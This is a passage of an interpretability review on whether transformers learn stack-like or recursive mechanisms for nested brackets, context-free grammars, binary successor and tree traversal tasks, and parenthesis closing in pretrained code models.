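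Masking the stack top, as Sharma and colleagues did, shows that a model depends on that connection but does not distinguish the two solutions. In a model that cancels closed pairs, the unclosed bracket also has to contribute through attention, so masking it would remove its type and cause the same collapse in accuracy. Masking one half of a closed pair would be a better test. A head that ignores closed pairs should be unaffected, while in a cancelling model the other half would be left uncancelled and could look like an unclosed bracket. Sharma and colleagues' random masking comes close to this test, and its small effect suggests that their models ignore closed pairs.

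Switching off a component can also do damage that has little to do with its function. When Jindal and Ju removed the whole first pass from the larger model, bracket errors stayed at their normal level and the share of valid molecules fell by just 0.5 points. They take this as evidence that the model depends on the bracket head specifically, not on early passes in general. But it also means that the model can balance brackets without anything the head does in the first pass, presumably because later passes compensate. The 23-point effect may arise because the rest of the block keeps running without the head's output and passes on a misleading result.

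Wen and colleagues describe a related problem in earlier research. When experimenters disabled heads without changing the rest of the network, the most important heads mostly had no clear interpretation. When they removed heads gradually and let the others adapt, most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. The two methods measure different kinds of importance, and the second somewhat changes the network the experimenters set out to explain.

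A causal test on one model also can't show what other training runs learn. Only one of the bracket models did its matching in the first layer. If Sharma and colleagues had masked only second-layer connections in that model, they could have wrongly concluded that it didn't need the top of the stack.

### What "uses a stack" can mean

The claim that transformers use a stack might mean that a head reads the most recent unclosed bracket, that the residual stream holds a list of all the open brackets, or only that the model gives the same answers as a stack. A model can have either of the first two without the other. In Wen and colleagues' uniform-attention construction, the vector contains the whole list, but no head picks out the top bracket. A head that reads the top bracket only needs to fetch one bracket at a time, so it doesn't require the residual stream to hold the whole list. The third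 meaning is true of any accurate model on the strings tested.

The training language may affect which solution a model learns. Wen and colleagues used two or three bracket types and short strings, while Friedman and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues used at least 20 types and much longer strings. The cancelling construction needs a separate direction for each combination of type and nesting depth. Dyck-(2, 4) therefore needs 8 directions, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Dyck-(20, 10) needs 200, but the models' vectors had at most 64 numbers. A trained network might fit them in by letting the directions overlap, but harder languages may still make this solution less likely and a head that looks up one bracket more likely. No one has yet tested this by training many models on both kinds of language and comparing them.

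The two solutions also differ in how they could handle deeper nesting. Matching depths can in principle work beyond the training limit, and it seems to have done so, with some errors, in Friedman and colleagues' models. The cancelling construction has no direction for a bracket at depth D + 1, so it is a shortcut that works at any length but only up to depth D. Two runs with the same training accuracy could therefore differ in whether they can handle nesting deeper than they saw in training.

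## Do transformers trained on recursive grammars and functions learn the recursion?

Without brackets to mark where units start and end, a reader may have to keep track of several possible analyses of the same words until later words rule some out. Recursive functions can be harder in another way, because the unfinished work at each level may include results that don't appear in the input.

### Why ambiguity calls for a table

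A context-free grammar is a set of rules that replace one symbol with several others until only words are left. One grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used to train transformers has the words 1, 2 and 3. Its rules include these five, with letters here in place of the paper's numbers for the hidden symbols:

$$P \to 1\,2 \qquad Q \to 1\,2\,1 \qquad R \to 2\,2\,1 \qquad T \to P\,P \qquad T \to Q\,R$$

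The string 1 2 1 2 is a T made of two P's. The string 1 2 1 2 2 1 starts with the same four words, but it is a T made of a Q and an R. The first two words are a P in the first string but only part of a Q in the second, so a reader who settles on either grouping before seeing what follows the fourth word will get one of the strings wrong.

Trying every possible grouping would work, but the number of groupings grows exponentially with the length of the string. Dynamic programming avoids this by recording what each stretch of words could be, starting with the shortest stretches. For the longer string, the table looks like this:

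| Words | Positions | Could be | Built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 1–2 | P | words |
| 1 2 1 | 1–3 | Q | words |
| 1 2 | 3–4 | P | words |
| 2 2 1 | 4–6 | R | words |
| 1 2 1 2 | 1–4 | T | P at 1–2, P at 3–4 |
| 1 2 1 2 2 1 | 1–6 | T | Q at 1–3, R at 4–6 |

The T at positions 1–4 can't be part of a parse of the whole string, because it leaves 2 1 over and no rule produces those two words alone. The program can make the entry without checking for this. It keeps both possibilities, and only one of them ends up covering the whole string.

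Let DP(i, j, a) be 1 if the symbol a can generate the words after position i, up to and including position j. For rules with two parts, one formula fills every longer entry:

$$\mathrm{DP}(i, j, a) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \mathrm{DP}(i, k, b) = \mathrm{DP}(k, j, c) = 1 \ \text{ for some rule } a \to b\,c \text{ and some } k$$

DP(0, 6, T) is 1 because DP(0, 3, Q) and DP(3, 6, R) are both 1. The work grows with the cube of the string's length. A recursive program could compute the same thing by calling itself on shorter substrings, but filling the table from the shortest substrings to the longest needs only loops.

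### Hidden symbols at the ends of phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars have seven levels of symbols, with the root at the top and the words at the bottom. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. In the hardest grammars, each level below the root has only three symbols, so the same short sequences often appear in different phrases. Strings can reach 729 words, and the median length in the hardest grammar is 247.

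These grammars are not recursive, although the paper describes such structures that way. Each level has its own symbols, as in Nandakumar and colleagues' grammars, so no phrase can contain another of its own kind. Every word comes from exactly six rounds of applying rules.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small (12 layers and 86 million parameters) on 4.9 billion freshly generated words. Given the first 50 words of a new string, the models usually completed it without breaking a rule of the grammar. They can't have simply memorised the strings, because the hardest grammar generates more than 10^80 of them. On that grammar, a version whose attention uses the distance between positions matched the true next-word probabilities much more closely than the original GPT-2 design, with an average divergence of 0.00043 compared with 0.00455.

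The researchers then trained linear probes to read, for each word, which hidden symbol covers it at each level. The probe could combine the last layer's vectors from the whole string, because the first word of a phrase often can't reveal what the phrase will turn out to be. The accuracies on the hardest grammar were:

| Level of the hidden symbol | Original design | Distance-based positions | Fixed uniform attention | Untrained network |
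|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, just above the words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| 2, just below the root | 85.9% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

At the last word of a phrase, the probe could identify the phrase from the vectors at that word and its immediate neighbours, without the rest of the string. This is a natural place to keep a table entry, since the phrase is first complete there.

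The attention patterns also fit. Most attention depended simply on distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance. The remaining attention ran mainly from the end of one phrase to the nearest earlier end of another. For example, in the string 1 2 1 2 2 1, Q ends at position 3 and R at position 6, so a model that combines them into a T at position 6 has to attend to position 3.

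But the results for fixed uniform attention weaken the case. Each head in that model averages over a window of fixed length, regardless of the words, so it can't attend selectively to the end of a phrase. Its vectors still reveal the hidden symbols as well as those of the model with distance-based positions. Its predictions were also better than the original design's, with a divergence of 0.00112. A network can therefore recover the hidden symbols without the attention pattern that is supposed to indicate dynamic programming. Attention to phrase ends may well account for some of the remaining gap between 0.00112 and 0.00043. Switching off the heads responsible would test this, but the paper's evidence comes from probes and average attention, not from interventions of that kind.

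Allen-Zhu and Li claim only that the transformer's computation resembles dynamic programming. The same dynamic program can be implemented in exponentially many ways, and they consider it nearly impossible to identify which one a transformer follows.

The grammars also limit what the results can show about recursion. The rules at level 3 differ from those at level 5, so a network could do equally well with a separate mechanism for each. The language has no eighth level, so extrapolation to deeper nesting can't be tested. The results bear mainly on resumption, which means returning to saved work that the input doesn't spell out. A model does this if it stores a finished phrase's symbol at the phrase's last word and reads it again when a larger phrase is complete. The probes and attention patterns suggest that the models do this, but don't prove it.

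### Building the structure, then using it

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) tracks how this computation develops during training. The grammar is smaller, with three rounds of rules and eight symbols at each level, and the model predicts only the last word of each sentence. Sentences have between 8 and 27 words. Each symbol has 18 randomly chosen rules, two with two parts and 16 with three. A quarter of all possible pairs and triples therefore count as phrases, so many sequences look like a phrase by accident.

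The best possible predictor here is the inside-outside algorithm, which adds probabilities and a second pass to the table. The inside pass works upwards from the words and computes how likely each hidden symbol is to generate each stretch. The outside pass works downwards from the root and computes how well each entry fits everything around it. In the earlier example, the T at positions 1–4 has an inside probability above zero, but if the whole string has to be a T, the entry's outside probability is zero because no parse can combine it with the 2 1 that follows.

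Because the rules are random, Parley could calculate how well a model should do if it used only some of the structure. The training curves levelled off close to these values, one after another. At first the model uses just the last two visible words, a and b, to predict the final word c. If a b c is a phrase, about two choices of c are possible. If a belongs to an earlier phrase and b c is a pair, about two choices are possible again, but mostly different ones. A model that knew the sentence ended in a triple would have a loss of about ln 2 = 0.69, and one that can't tell has a loss of about

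$$\ln 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

The model next learned to recognise the triple before the last one, which shows where the final phrase begins, and its loss fell to the lower value. It then learned to use two levels of rules, and finally all three. At each stage, a probe became able to decode the hidden symbol that, according to the calculation, the model would need.

Different layers seemed to handle different parts of the computation. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the highest of the three probed symbols became readable around the middle layer, while the predictions Parley read from the last position kept improving through the second half of the network. This order fits an inside pass followed by an outside pass, but predictions could also improve gradually under many other algorithms, and Parley used only probes.

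Transformers needed fewer layers when every training sentence had the same tree shape. In that case, three layers were enough for three levels of rules. A probe could read the best prediction based on k levels right after layer k, so each level had its own layer and the model did not reuse a layer across levels. This is a sensible solution because the rules differ from level to level. When the tree shapes varied, three-layer models never reached the best possible loss, even with wider vectors and very long training. Six layers worked well, and 12 brought no further gain.

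Parley tested all the models on sentences in which every rule has three parts, and calls this shape practically unseen. Only one training sentence in 8,192 has it, but the model trained on 128 new sentences at each of more than two million steps, so by the last checkpoint it had seen about 33,000 sentences with this shape. Those were a tiny share of the roughly 10^16 possible, so the model had clearly learned rules. The test did not include a new shape or a fourth level.

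### Longer input and deeper input

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, studied grammars that do allow recursion. One of them generates nested parentheses:

$$L_0 \to (L_1)\ \text{[70\%]} \ \mid \ L_0\,L_0\ \text{[30\%]} \qquad\qquad L_1 \to (L_1)\ \text{[80\%]} \ \mid \ a\ \text{[20\%]}$$

They trained very small transformers on its strings, then made the context longer either by repeating `(a)`, which returns to nesting depth 0 each time, or by opening more and more brackets, as in `((((((`. The difference between the model's next-symbol probabilities and the true ones stayed small on the flat contexts, however long they became, but grew with nesting depth on the deep ones. The researchers also tried putting a flat, nested or ungrammatical prefix before the deep part, and the error still reached about 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200 in all three cases.

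Whether the model has seen one opening bracket or 200, it should predict `(` with 80% probability and `a` with 20%. It could get this right at every depth by looking only at the last symbol, without remembering any open brackets. The errors therefore show a failure of reuse, in which the model treats a phrase differently depending on how many other phrases surround it. They aren't evidence that it has lost track of a stack. A test of resumption would have to put an `a` after the opening brackets and check whether the model closes exactly as many as are open.

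Rarity is only part of the explanation. After one bracket opens, the chance that 199 more follow directly is 0.8^199, or about 5 × 10^−20, so the training data would never have contained such a string. Thirty copies of `(a)` in a row are even rarer, since each copy needs the 20% option, but the parts of that string are familiar and its nesting depth never exceeds 1.

The paper's theory rests on an assumption that amounts to reuse. Schulz and colleagues call a model context-insensitive if it makes the same predictions for a phrase wherever the phrase occurs. They use a grammar in which S becomes x with probability p and otherwise becomes (S and S). On average S then contains 2(1 − p) further copies of itself. If the model is context-insensitive, each copy repeats the whole error, so the total divergence D satisfies

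$$D = C + 2(1-p)\,D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{C}{2p - 1}$$

where C is the error that a single expansion contributes. With p = 0.9 the total is 1.25C, and with p = 0.6 it is 5C. Errors in small transformers grew in roughly this way as p approached 0.5. The formula describes averages over the training distribution, where deep strings hardly count, so it can hold approximately for a model that fails at depth 200. Low training loss on a recursive grammar is weak evidence of reuse for the same reason.

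The small transformers also improved on all parts of a grammar at once, whereas Parley's models learned in stages. Schulz and colleagues point out that an earlier study that also found stages used models that predicted only the last word and grammars that had no recursion. Both are true of Parley's setup too.

Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights would model this grammar correctly up to some very large depth, but that gradient descent doesn't find those weights. The first claim is surely right for the predictions they tested, since the last symbol is enough to make them. The second is a plausible interpretation of the result.

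They add an anecdotal check on GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. It correctly evaluated all five long sums of 50 small expressions, each with at most two levels of parentheses, but only two of five single expressions with seven levels. The sample is tiny, and the deep expressions also involve harder arithmetic. In the printed examples, the long sum comes to 707,449/1,260 and the deep expression to 892,410,719/448,320,600. Nested multiplication and division produce unwieldy fractions, which could cause mistakes even in a model that parses every parenthesis correctly. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which works for several minutes before it answers, solved all the examples, possibly with the help of a calculator or a program.

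### Adding one to a binary number

With functions, researchers can choose how much unfinished work a task requires. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on two of them. The first adds one to a binary number, which they write as a chain of symbols. `O1` is the number one, `X0` doubles whatever follows it, and `X1` doubles it and adds one. Eleven is therefore `X1 X1 X0 O1`, which is the usual 1011 written backwards. Three rules define the successor function s:

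| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| s `O1` | `X0 O1` |
| s (`X0` b) | `X1` b |
| s (`X1` b) | `X0` (s b) |

The third rule is recursive, and it does the job of carrying a one in ordinary addition. For eleven it applies twice:

s (`X1 X1 X0 O1`) → `X0` (s (`X1 X0 O1`)) → `X0 X0` (s (`X0 O1`)) → `X0 X0 X1 O1`

The result is twelve. A program can write each `X0` before computing the rest, so it leaves no step pending. Working in this order, it reuses the same rules but hardly needs to resume earlier steps.

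Each model had a two-layer encoder, which reads the input, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the output one symbol at a time. The models learned from pairs of numbers, in some runs up to 131,072. Separate models learned the order above and the natural order, which starts with the highest digit. To find out what the models were doing, the researchers changed symbols the decoder had already written, or swapped position labels, partway through its output and watched what it wrote next.

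In the natural order, eleven is `O1 X0 X1 X1` and twelve is `O1 X1 X0 X0`. The reconstructed algorithm has two steps:

1. Work out from the input how long the answer is and where the part that stays unchanged ends.
2. Copy the unchanged part, write one `X1`, and fill the remaining places with `X0`.

For eleven, the model copies `O1`, writes `X1` and adds two `X0`s. It relies on positions more than on symbols to do this. When the researchers corrupted part of the output, the model could still write the rest correctly. When they moved the position label that marks the end of the unchanged part, the model started writing `X1` and `X0`s at the next step.

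In the reverse order, the model writes `X0`s until it reaches the place for the first `X1`, and copies everything after that. It decides whether to copy by checking if its output already contains an `X1`. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing one of the early `X0`s to `X1`. In about 93% of cases, the model immediately switched to copying and made no mistakes in the remaining symbols.

In both orders, one attention head in the decoder's last layer concentrates on the symbol where the model switches from one kind of output to the other. Zhang and colleagues call it a recursion head, though it only marks a boundary. At higher learning rates, the head became more specialised, and the natural-order models followed their algorithm more accurately on long numbers.

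### Predicting which numbers fail

The natural-order algorithm doesn't handle binary numbers consisting only of ones. For example, fifteen is `O1 X1 X1 X1`, and its successor is `O1 X0 X0 X0 X0`. The carry runs through every digit, so no part of the input stays unchanged in its place. The answer also contains no `X1`, so the algorithm has nowhere to begin step 2. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on these numbers, and it failed on all of them.

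In 91% of the failures, the answer was one `X0` too short, so the successor of fifteen came out as eight. This happens because the model looks for the end of the unchanged part and finds a position before the number starts. It writes `O1` there, which uses up one place, and then stops at the usual point. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also reports 91%, but as the share of failures that the reconstructed algorithm predicts, while the later paper's figure is the share of failures with this particular error.

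An answer that is exactly one symbol short is much more specific to this algorithm than failure alone. Only 17 of the numbers up to 131,072 consist entirely of ones, so almost any model would have had few examples to learn from and would probably fail on them. Repeating the rare cases in the training data greatly improved accuracy on them and barely affected other numbers. But Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing which cases to repeat requires knowing the learned algorithm.

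Models trained on the two orders also extrapolate differently. When the training data contained only short carries, accuracy on longer ones fell steeply in natural-order models trained with a low learning rate but stayed fairly high in reverse-order models. Consistent with this, a linear probe found some information about how far into the carry the decoder was in natural-order models, but none in reverse-order models. The reverse-order algorithm doesn't need this information because it only has to check for an earlier `X1`.

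### Tree traversals

The second function lists the labels in a binary tree. Take a tree with `a` at the root, `c` on its left and `t` on its right. Zhang and colleagues write it as

`Branch a (Branch c Leaf Leaf) (Branch t Leaf Leaf)`

Suppose a tree has the label a at its root, c as its left child and t as its right child. A preorder traversal lists each label before its two subtrees, which gives a c t. An inorder traversal lists the left subtree, then the label, then the right subtree, which gives c a t. Both functions call themselves once on each subtree, and their definitions look almost identical.

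The input already lists the labels in preorder, so a model can produce a preorder traversal by copying them from left to right and skipping everything else. Inorder traversal is a proper test of resumption because the root comes first in the input, but the model must hold it back until it has output the whole left subtree. If that subtree has left branches of its own, the model must hold back several labels at once and output the most recent one first.

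Two-layer models trained on 20,000 random trees five or six levels deep could do preorder traversals of tree shapes absent from training, but failed completely at inorder ones. During preorder traversals, they attended to the labels and not to the parentheses or empty leaves, as one would expect from a model that skips through the input from label to label.

Zhang and colleagues also broke the traversals into steps. One step of an inorder traversal turns the tree above into

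inorder(`c` subtree), `a`, inorder(`t` subtree)

Separate models were trained to carry out one, two or more steps of a traversal at a time. For preorder, the models did better on the whole traversal than on the steps. A recursive solver gets the whole right by getting each step right, so this is good evidence that the models' success at preorder does not come from recursion.

A model that performs one step does need the parentheses to find where the left subtree ends. Zhang and colleagues used activation patching on one head at a time and found that the heads that mattered most attended to particular parentheses. To mark an unfinished subtree in a preorder step, for example, the model attended to the parenthesis just before the subtree's root, the next opening parenthesis and the last closing one. These patterns are the evidence for the shortcut described earlier, in which the model strips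 off a fixed number of parentheses instead of keeping a count that would work at any depth. The researchers describe the patching results as suggestive and didn't trace the full circuit.

If heads specialise by nesting depth, as Zhang and colleagues argue, more heads should help with more deeply nested trees. Four-layer models did improve with more heads. However, adding layers or widening the vectors also improved performance, so the gain from more heads is only weak evidence that heads specialise this way.

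### Recursive tasks and recursive algorithms

Zhang and colleagues accurately describe the learned successor algorithms as systematic but non-recursive. However, the algorithm for the reverse order is correct and the one for the natural order is not. In the reverse order, a loop that remembers only whether the carry is over computes the successor of a number of any length, and most programmers would write it that way. The function is defined recursively but doesn't need recursion, so the remaining errors of a model that learns the loop come from executing it imperfectly. The natural-order algorithm gives wrong answers for a whole class of numbers even when executed perfectly.

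Dynamic programming shows the same distinction on a harder problem. Given enough time and memory, the table handles phrases nested to any depth without suspending one call to start another. If a transformer filled in such a table, it would be handling recursive structure with a non-recursive algorithm, and that shouldn't count against it. A mechanism falls short when its parts work only at particular levels, like the fixed number of parentheses in the tree models or the separate layer for each level in Parley's simplest case.

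In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer trained to find paths in trees. Based on correlational and causal evidence, they describe its mechanism as recurrent but limited to a fixed depth. The mechanism runs in parallel and stores intermediate results at selected token positions.

The word "recurrent" suggests reuse because the same kind of step repeats, though each layer has its own weights for it. The stored results satisfy part of the resumption test. The model saves partial work where later layers can read it, as a dynamic program does with its table, but nothing in this arrangement requires the model to use the last saved result first. The model can also follow a path with more steps than it has layers if different positions work out pieces of the path in parallel and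 a later layer joins them. Shortcuts to automata similarly cover a long input in a few rounds by merging neighbouring instructions. The number of layers still limits the path length, and according to Brinkmann and colleagues this limit is part of the mechanism itself.

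## How do pretrained language models close nested parentheses in code?

Language models trained on ordinary text and code learn to close brackets as a by-product of predicting the next token. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven such models on short lines of Python: Llama2-7b, CodeLlama-7b, Pythia-6.9b and the four sizes of GPT-2. The models were released between 2019 and 2023 and have 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

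### A choice among four tokens

Each prompt is a comment followed by an unfinished line of code:

`#print the string 454`
`print(str(str(454`

The correct continuation is `)))`. The tokenizers of all seven models have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, and longer runs take several tokens. So the models close these brackets with one choice among `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, whereas the models trained on Dyck strings close brackets one at a time. A model could also write `)` three times, but Rai and colleagues found that models hardly ever succeeded when they departed from the tokenizer's grouping.

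These prompts use only one type of bracket, and none has closed, so the nesting depth at the end is the number of opening parentheses, which ranges from 1 to 4. Prompts at the same depth differ only in their three-digit number. Every model scored at least 99% at depths 1 and 2, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% at depth 4.

### Scoring one component at a time

Rai and colleagues looked for the attention heads and MLP neurons that push a model directly towards the right token. Each of them adds a vector h to the residual stream at the last position. The model's final step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying h alone by that matrix gives the component's own scores:

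$$\text{scores} = h\,W_U$$

A component is right on a prompt if it scores the correct token at least as high as each of the other three. Rai and colleagues count it as accurate at a given depth if it is right on at least 70% of the prompts at that depth.

| Model | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 4 | Heads in the model | Heads accurate at one depth | Heads accurate at several depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
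| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

Most of the accurate components are accurate at only one depth. Across the seven models, 145 heads are accurate at one depth, 22 at two, one at three and one at four. Among neurons, 4,517 are accurate at one depth and 17 at two. The head accurate at all four depths is head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b (L30H0). It is right on almost every prompt, while the full model averages 96% accuracy.

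Rai and colleagues say that a component accurate at more than one depth implements a "sound mechanism", and they call less reliable components "faulty". Accuracy at a single depth is weak evidence that a component responds to nesting, because a head that always preferred `))` would be right on every prompt at depth 2 and wrong on all the others. Miller, Rai and Yao found a head like this in CodeLlama-7b in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025). It promotes `))` however many parentheses are open, which helps when two closing parentheses are needed and hurts when three or four are.

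The method also misses any component that affects the output only through later layers. If an early head counts the open parentheses and a later head uses that count, the method attributes the answer only to the later head.

### Noisy promotion

An MLP neuron has a fixed output vector v, which the model multiplies by a coefficient m that depends on the input. The neuron's token scores are therefore a fixed list of scores, one per token, multiplied by m. A positive m keeps the order of the list and a negative m reverses it, so only two of the four closing-parenthesis tokens can score highest among the four. This means a neuron can be accurate at no more than two nesting depths.

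Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b promotes different closing-parenthesis tokens depending on the sign of its coefficient. The neuron has a fixed ranking of tokens, and a positive coefficient promotes those at the top while a negative one promotes those at the bottom. The token `)` is among the ten lowest, while `)))` and `))))` are among the fifty highest. On prompts that need one closing parenthesis, the coefficient averages −1.04, which promotes `)`. On prompts that need four, it averages 1.29, which promotes `))))` but also `)))`.

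Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion: a component raises the scores of the right token and wrong ones together. To measure how common it is, they count a token as promoted if its score is at least half of the component's highest score. Recall is how often a component promotes a token when that token is the right answer, and precision is how often a promoted token is the right answer. A few components had high recall, but almost none had high precision.

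A model can still be accurate when its components are noisy. Suppose one component adds 2 to the scores of both `)))` and `))))`, and another adds 1 to both `))` and `)))`. The totals are 1 for `))`, 3 for `)))` and 2 for `))))`, so the right token scores highest at depth 3 even though each component scored it the same as a wrong one. An imprecise component can therefore be useful in combination with others, so "faulty" may be too harsh a word for some of them.

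### Amplifying the reliable heads

If unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, amplifying the reliable ones should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads first by the number of depths at which they are accurate, then by a score combining precision and recall. They multiplied the top heads' outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for every prompt and token position.

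Amplifying ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% at depths 3 and 4. At depth 3, five heads were enough, whereas amplifying sixty neurons had no effect. With up to sixty heads amplified, every model reached about 100% at every depth, except GPT-2 Small at depth 4.

Accuracy at depths 1 and 2 stayed almost perfect, which makes this more convincing. If the amplified heads simply favoured longer runs of parentheses, they would have raised accuracy at depth 4 but lowered it at depth 1. So together they must carry information about how many parentheses the prompt needs. The method also doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. A similar procedure for arithmetic left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition and subtraction.

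To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues amplified 20 heads and ran the three largest models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so CodeLlama solved one fewer, Pythia one more and Llama 2 nine more. These results suggest that general coding ability didn't suffer much, but they don't show that the models made fewer bracket errors in those programs, because HumanEval only measures whether a program passes its tests.

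Rai and colleagues also tried ranking heads by activation patching, which finds heads that matter anywhere in the computation. Amplifying the heads ranked this way worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters, but in the three smaller GPT-2 models it failed at depth 4 even with sixty heads. Some important heads prepare information for later layers, and amplifying them can disrupt those layers. When Rai and colleagues added five such heads to the ten that had fixed GPT-2 Medium, its accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%.

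The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching, which needs prompts that the model answers correctly. None of the GPT-2 models answered any depth-4 prompts correctly, so their rankings came from shallower prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 XL didn't answer any depth-3 prompts correctly either, and the ranking still worked at that depth.

Activation patching also gives some evidence about whether models reuse the same mechanism at different depths. Rai and colleagues kept all the MLPs and measured how many of the top-ranked heads they also had to keep to reproduce most of the model's preference for the right token. They counted a head separately at each token position. CodeLlama needed 31 at depth 1, 23 at depth 2, 5 at depth 3 and 152 at depth 4. Pythia needed 6, 5, 146 and 157 at the same depths. A single mechanism shared by all depths would more naturally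 give similar numbers, although keeping heads in order of importance doesn't find the smallest possible set. Pythia can also reach the answer through different heads. At depth 4, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised its accuracy to about 100%.

### What the best head reads

The attention head L30H0 comes closest to a mechanism that works at every depth, but the two papers describe its attention differently. Rai and colleagues write that it attends mainly to the first unclosed function name, while Miller and colleagues write that it attends to the innermost unclosed call. In `print(str(str(454`, the first unclosed name from the left is `print` and the innermost is the second `str`.

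The difference matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at `print` can't contain anything about the calls after it, so apart from the effect of the number in the comment, it is the same whether the answer is `)` or `))))`. If L30H0 read only that vector, it could distinguish the four cases only by how strongly it attended. The vector at the innermost `str` can contain the number of calls opened so far, which is the number of closing parentheses needed. If L30H0 attends there, it could be copying a count that earlier layers made. The attention pattern doesn't suggest in either case that the head itself counts.

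Prompts in which some calls have already closed are a better test, and Miller and colleagues included many. One of them is

`print(list(list(tuple([2]))`

Four parentheses have opened and two have closed, so the answer is `))`. The innermost unclosed call is the first `list`, which is the second call in the line. Finding that call and reading its nesting depth gives the right answer, but counting only opening parentheses gives four. According to Miller and colleagues, head L30H0 promotes the correct number of closing parentheses on such prompts, whether two, three or four are missing. This somewhat resembles the second step of the count-then-match network, in which a head attends to an earlier unclosed bracket.

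Miller and colleagues tested CodeLlama on 168 prompts with 2 to 12 opening parentheses, and it answered 88% correctly. All 20 errors were on prompts with 9 to 11 opening parentheses and three closing ones missing. The model made no errors when four were missing, but those prompts never had more than eight opening parentheses. A prompt with 11 opened and 8 closed ends at the same nesting depth as `print(str(str(12`, so the final depth can't explain the failures. Miller and colleagues conjecture that the model struggles to count both kinds of parenthesis and subtract. An attention head that has to find the right call among many closed ones could also fail on these prompts.

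The correct token also emerged late. Miller and colleagues applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each of CodeLlama's 32 layers. The correct token typically first ranked highest at layer 25 when two closing parentheses were missing, and only in the last few layers when three or four were missing. Extra nesting seems to make the problem harder for the model, but that difficulty could delay the answer even if the model doesn't use one layer for each level of nesting.

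### What the templates leave out

In Rai and colleagues' prompts, the length of the input is enough to determine the correct token. Every number has three digits, CodeLlama splits numbers into digits, and each extra `str(` adds two tokens. All prompts at the same nesting depth are therefore equally long, so a component could predict the right token from its position alone. The proportion of opening parentheses also rises with depth, so the averaging mechanism that Gao and colleagues found in a small code model could work as well. Adding words to the comment would change both the length and this proportion without changing the nesting. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated how well their method works.

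The prompts also don't test whether the model can finish an inner call, write something else and return to the outer call, because it closes everything with a single token. Nor does it need to keep track of the order of different brackets. Real code requires both, as in `f(a[g(x)], y)`, where the model must close the square bracket, then write another argument before closing the outer parenthesis.

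Choosing the right type of closing symbol is a separate operation from counting. In another of their tasks, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. This lookup resembles the one that small Dyck models use to read the stack top, but it doesn't need to skip closed pairs, because the strings don't nest. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies another unnested case, where a language model predicts `>` after `< u , v`. It traces the prediction to 158 small parts of the weights, most of them apparently specialised for closing brackets and similar symbols. Attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 carries information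 forward from the `<`.

### A pretrained model on Dyck strings

The best evidence that a pretrained language model represents the order of its open brackets comes from Dyck strings. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gave Pythia-1B strings from Dyck-(4, 16) without training it on them. At positions where a closing bracket came next, the model predicted the right one about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

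They modelled the part of the residual stream that depends on the stack as a sum with one contribution for each open bracket:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(o_i + e_{i,\,\text{type}(i)}\right)$$

Here d is the nesting depth, b is a constant vector, o_i indicates that level i is occupied, and e gives the type of the bracket at that level. For the first six levels, these contributions span 24 directions. Removing these 24 directions from the outputs of five MLPs and three heads in early layers cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

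The representation of bracket type also looked similar at every level. On strings nested up to 15 levels deep, the four type vectors formed nearly the same shape at each level, up to rotation, though they were about six times as large at level 15 as at level 1. A model with an unrelated representation for each level wouldn't show this regularity. This suggests reuse, but doesn't prove that the same operation reads the vectors at every level.

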